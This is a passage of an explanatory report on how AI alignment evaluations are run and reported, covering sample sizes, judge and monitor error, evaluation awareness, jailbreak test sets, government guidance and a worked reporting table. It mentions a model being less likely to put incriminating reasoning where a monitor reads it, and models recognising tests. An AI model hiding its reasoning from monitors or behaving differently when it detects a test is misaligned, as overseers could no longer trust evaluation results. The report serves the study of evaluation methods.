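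A reader can check the claim about simulated coding work from the counts. If the tasks are independent and the monitor treats both models alike, 34 flags for Astra against 73 for Sol gives a *p*-value below 0.001. The second assumption is weaker, because OpenAI identified misbehaviour by having a monitor judge the model's written reasoning, and it also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. If the monitor caught Astra's violations only 47% as often as Sol's, the difference would disappear. To rule this out, a reader needs the monitor's error rate on each model for this kind of misbehaviour.

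Apollo's result shows how a large number of runs can give a false sense of precision. With 17 failures in 10,000 runs, the standard error is about 0.04 percentage points, but all the runs come from one simulated research task. Apollo also found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41–51% of samples, depending on its reasoning effort. Apollo didn't consider the low failure rates substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

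UK AISI's rate fell from 12% to 0.4% when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, so a line of text shared by all the samples can change the result substantially. The card's summary gives the number of samples but not the number of distinct scenarios.

Settings can also change a headline figure. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Sol's rate on what appears to be the planted-target test as 48%, while the card gives 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort. The difference probably comes from the effort setting. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) says that for capability tests, the launch post reports the highest score at any effort. Picking the best of several settings biases the score upward in the same way as picking the luckiest of several training methods. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the card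 doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran the tests.

OpenAI's dated change log is worth copying. The company used it to record that it had corrected health scores after a configuration error, updated some alignment tests, and added Astra's results on the new versions. Without such a log, two papers could correctly cite different figures for the same model and test.

Records of other evaluations have even larger gaps. Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models, mostly on capability tests. The record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the maximum response length, in 96.5% of cases. Both the developer and an outside party had reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. The outside parties' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none. Some of the missing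 settings may be in documents that the researchers' tools didn't read.

Outside checks are also rare. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the pairs had a result from only one party. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. That threshold ignores sampling error, so some of the disagreements may be noise.

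### Official guidance

Government guidance now covers much of the reporting list, but it is voluntary and mostly concerns capability tests. NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft in January 2026, announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and took comments until the end of March. The draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run them, and analyse and report the results.

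In NIST's other 2026 publication, Keller and colleagues ask evaluators to state which kind of accuracy they are estimating and to disclose the assumptions behind the interval. They also recommend considering generalised linear mixed models, which are closely related to the hierarchical models described earlier. In tests of 22 language models, these gave narrower intervals for performance on new questions than simple averages did, but required more assumptions. Mixed models also estimate each question's difficulty, which can reveal faulty questions. In an alignment test, a scenario that every language model fails might have a misleading email or a bad judging rule.

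*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the international guidance from NAAIMES, recommends keeping full logs of the tested model's responses and the judge's verdicts, along with the model version, provider, settings and code version. It also recommends that evaluators report any signs that the model recognised the test.

As a rule of thumb, NAAIMES suggests using 70–80% of the items to tune prompts and settings and keeping 20–30% for the final score, though it says the right split depends on the case. The suggested split doesn't suit a small alignment test. With 40 scenarios, it leaves 8 to 12 for the final score, and a perfect score on 10 scenarios only shows that the failure rate is probably below 26%. A developer making a claim about generalisation should tune on a small set and keep most of the scenarios for the final test.

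### How practice has changed since 2025

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, reviewed research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help. Common test sets had only 100 to 500 prompts, and some studies used as few as 40 of them, often without documenting which ones or why. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, so a test of this size can only distinguish between two attacks if their success rates differ substantially.

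The review also found problems that larger test sets wouldn't solve. In one experiment, reasonable choices of prompt template, token filter and numerical precision changed the success rate of the same attack from 71% to 85%. When two popular judges scored more than 5 million responses, the gap between the resulting attack success rates varied by up to 24 percentage points across models.

Since then, some test sets have grown to many thousands of scenarios, as in Liu and colleagues' study of value transfer and OpenAI's simulation of coding work. Some teams also check their judges against human labels, and statistical advice for small tests has improved a lot.

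Small samples have not disappeared, however. The original ANIMA study relied on 26 questions, and many studies still train only one model per recipe.

Beyer and colleagues also make a good case for small tests, which are cheap, let researchers try ideas quickly, and are enough when the effect is large. Li and colleagues didn't need thousands of scenarios to show a fall from 68% to 5%. A small test becomes a problem when the developer uses it to support a claim about a small difference or a rare failure.

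### Secret scenarios and the cost of reporting

The strongest argument against full disclosure is that a published scenario soon stops being held out. Developers can train on it, and text about it may end up in future models' pretraining data. Even a description can reveal too much. OpenAI's card explains how the planted target works and what weakness it contains, so a later model trained on the card might recognise the trap.

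Secrecy also has a cost, because readers can't judge how far hidden scenarios are from the training data or whether the judge scored them sensibly. A developer can reduce this cost in several ways:

- Release the scenario-level results with labels for topic, format and template, but without the text. This is enough to recalculate the intervals.
- Publish a random sample of the scenarios and keep the rest for later tests. The sample has to be random, or the developer could show only the best ones.
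- Publish a cryptographic hash of the full list before testing. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and anyone who later sees the list can use it to confirm that the list hasn't changed.
- Let an outside evaluator inspect the scenarios or run the test.

NIST began a programme of the last kind in July 2026. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that researchers can contribute original datasets, and that NIST tests leading models on them without giving the developers access to the data. This reduces the risk that a model has trained on the test. Readers still have to trust that NIST and the contributors chose suitable scenarios, and developers could still fit their methods to the scores by submitting repeatedly.

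Only a few items on the list would add much work for the developer, who already knows the numbers of scenarios and runs, the settings, the dates and the model versions. Reuel and colleagues note that evaluators have rarely adopted forms they must fill in by hand, so their tool extracts the information from existing records.

Human labels, new scenarios and extra training runs are expensive. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking the judge against about 100 responses reviewed by hand, which could expose a large bias but can't measure a small error rate precisely. Ortin limits the number of test runs by repeating the test only until the interval is narrow enough. This works well for a claim about a fixed list of scenarios. In the worked case, though, testing would stop early because the runs agree, and the uncertainty about new scenarios would remain. A developer who can't afford extra training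 runs can report that there was only one and limit the claim to that model.

Leaving out information can also create work for others. Beyer and colleagues point out that when a team tests on an undocumented subset, later researchers have to rerun all the earlier methods to make a fair comparison.

### A report of the worked case

Here is the reporting list filled in for the worked case, including the gaps:

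| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Scenarios | 40, not used in training or in choosing the method; distance from the training data not measured |
| Runs | 5 per scenario for each model |
| Failures | 24 of 200 responses before training (12%), 10 of 200 after (5%) |
| Scenarios that changed | 4 improved, none got worse, 36 stayed the same |
| Training runs | 1, with no control model |
| Fall in the misalignment rate | 7 points, with a 95% interval of −0.2 to 14.2 |
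| What the interval covers | New scenarios and new runs, but not new training runs |
| Significance test | Exact sign test, *p* = 0.125; analysis not fixed in advance |
| Judge | Error rates not measured |
| Settings, versions and dates | Not recorded |
| Other benchmarks | None |
| Evaluation awareness | Not measured |

The missing settings and dates weaken even the claim about these 40 scenarios. Random variation between runs almost certainly can't explain the fall in misbehaviour on them, but a change in the software or the judge could. The developer would need to confirm that both tests used the same conditions, and someone would need to read the failed responses and a sample of the others and agree with the judge. The strongest conclusion would then be: "After training, this model misbehaved less often on these 40 scenarios. The results favour a lower misalignment rate on similar new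 scenarios but do not establish one."
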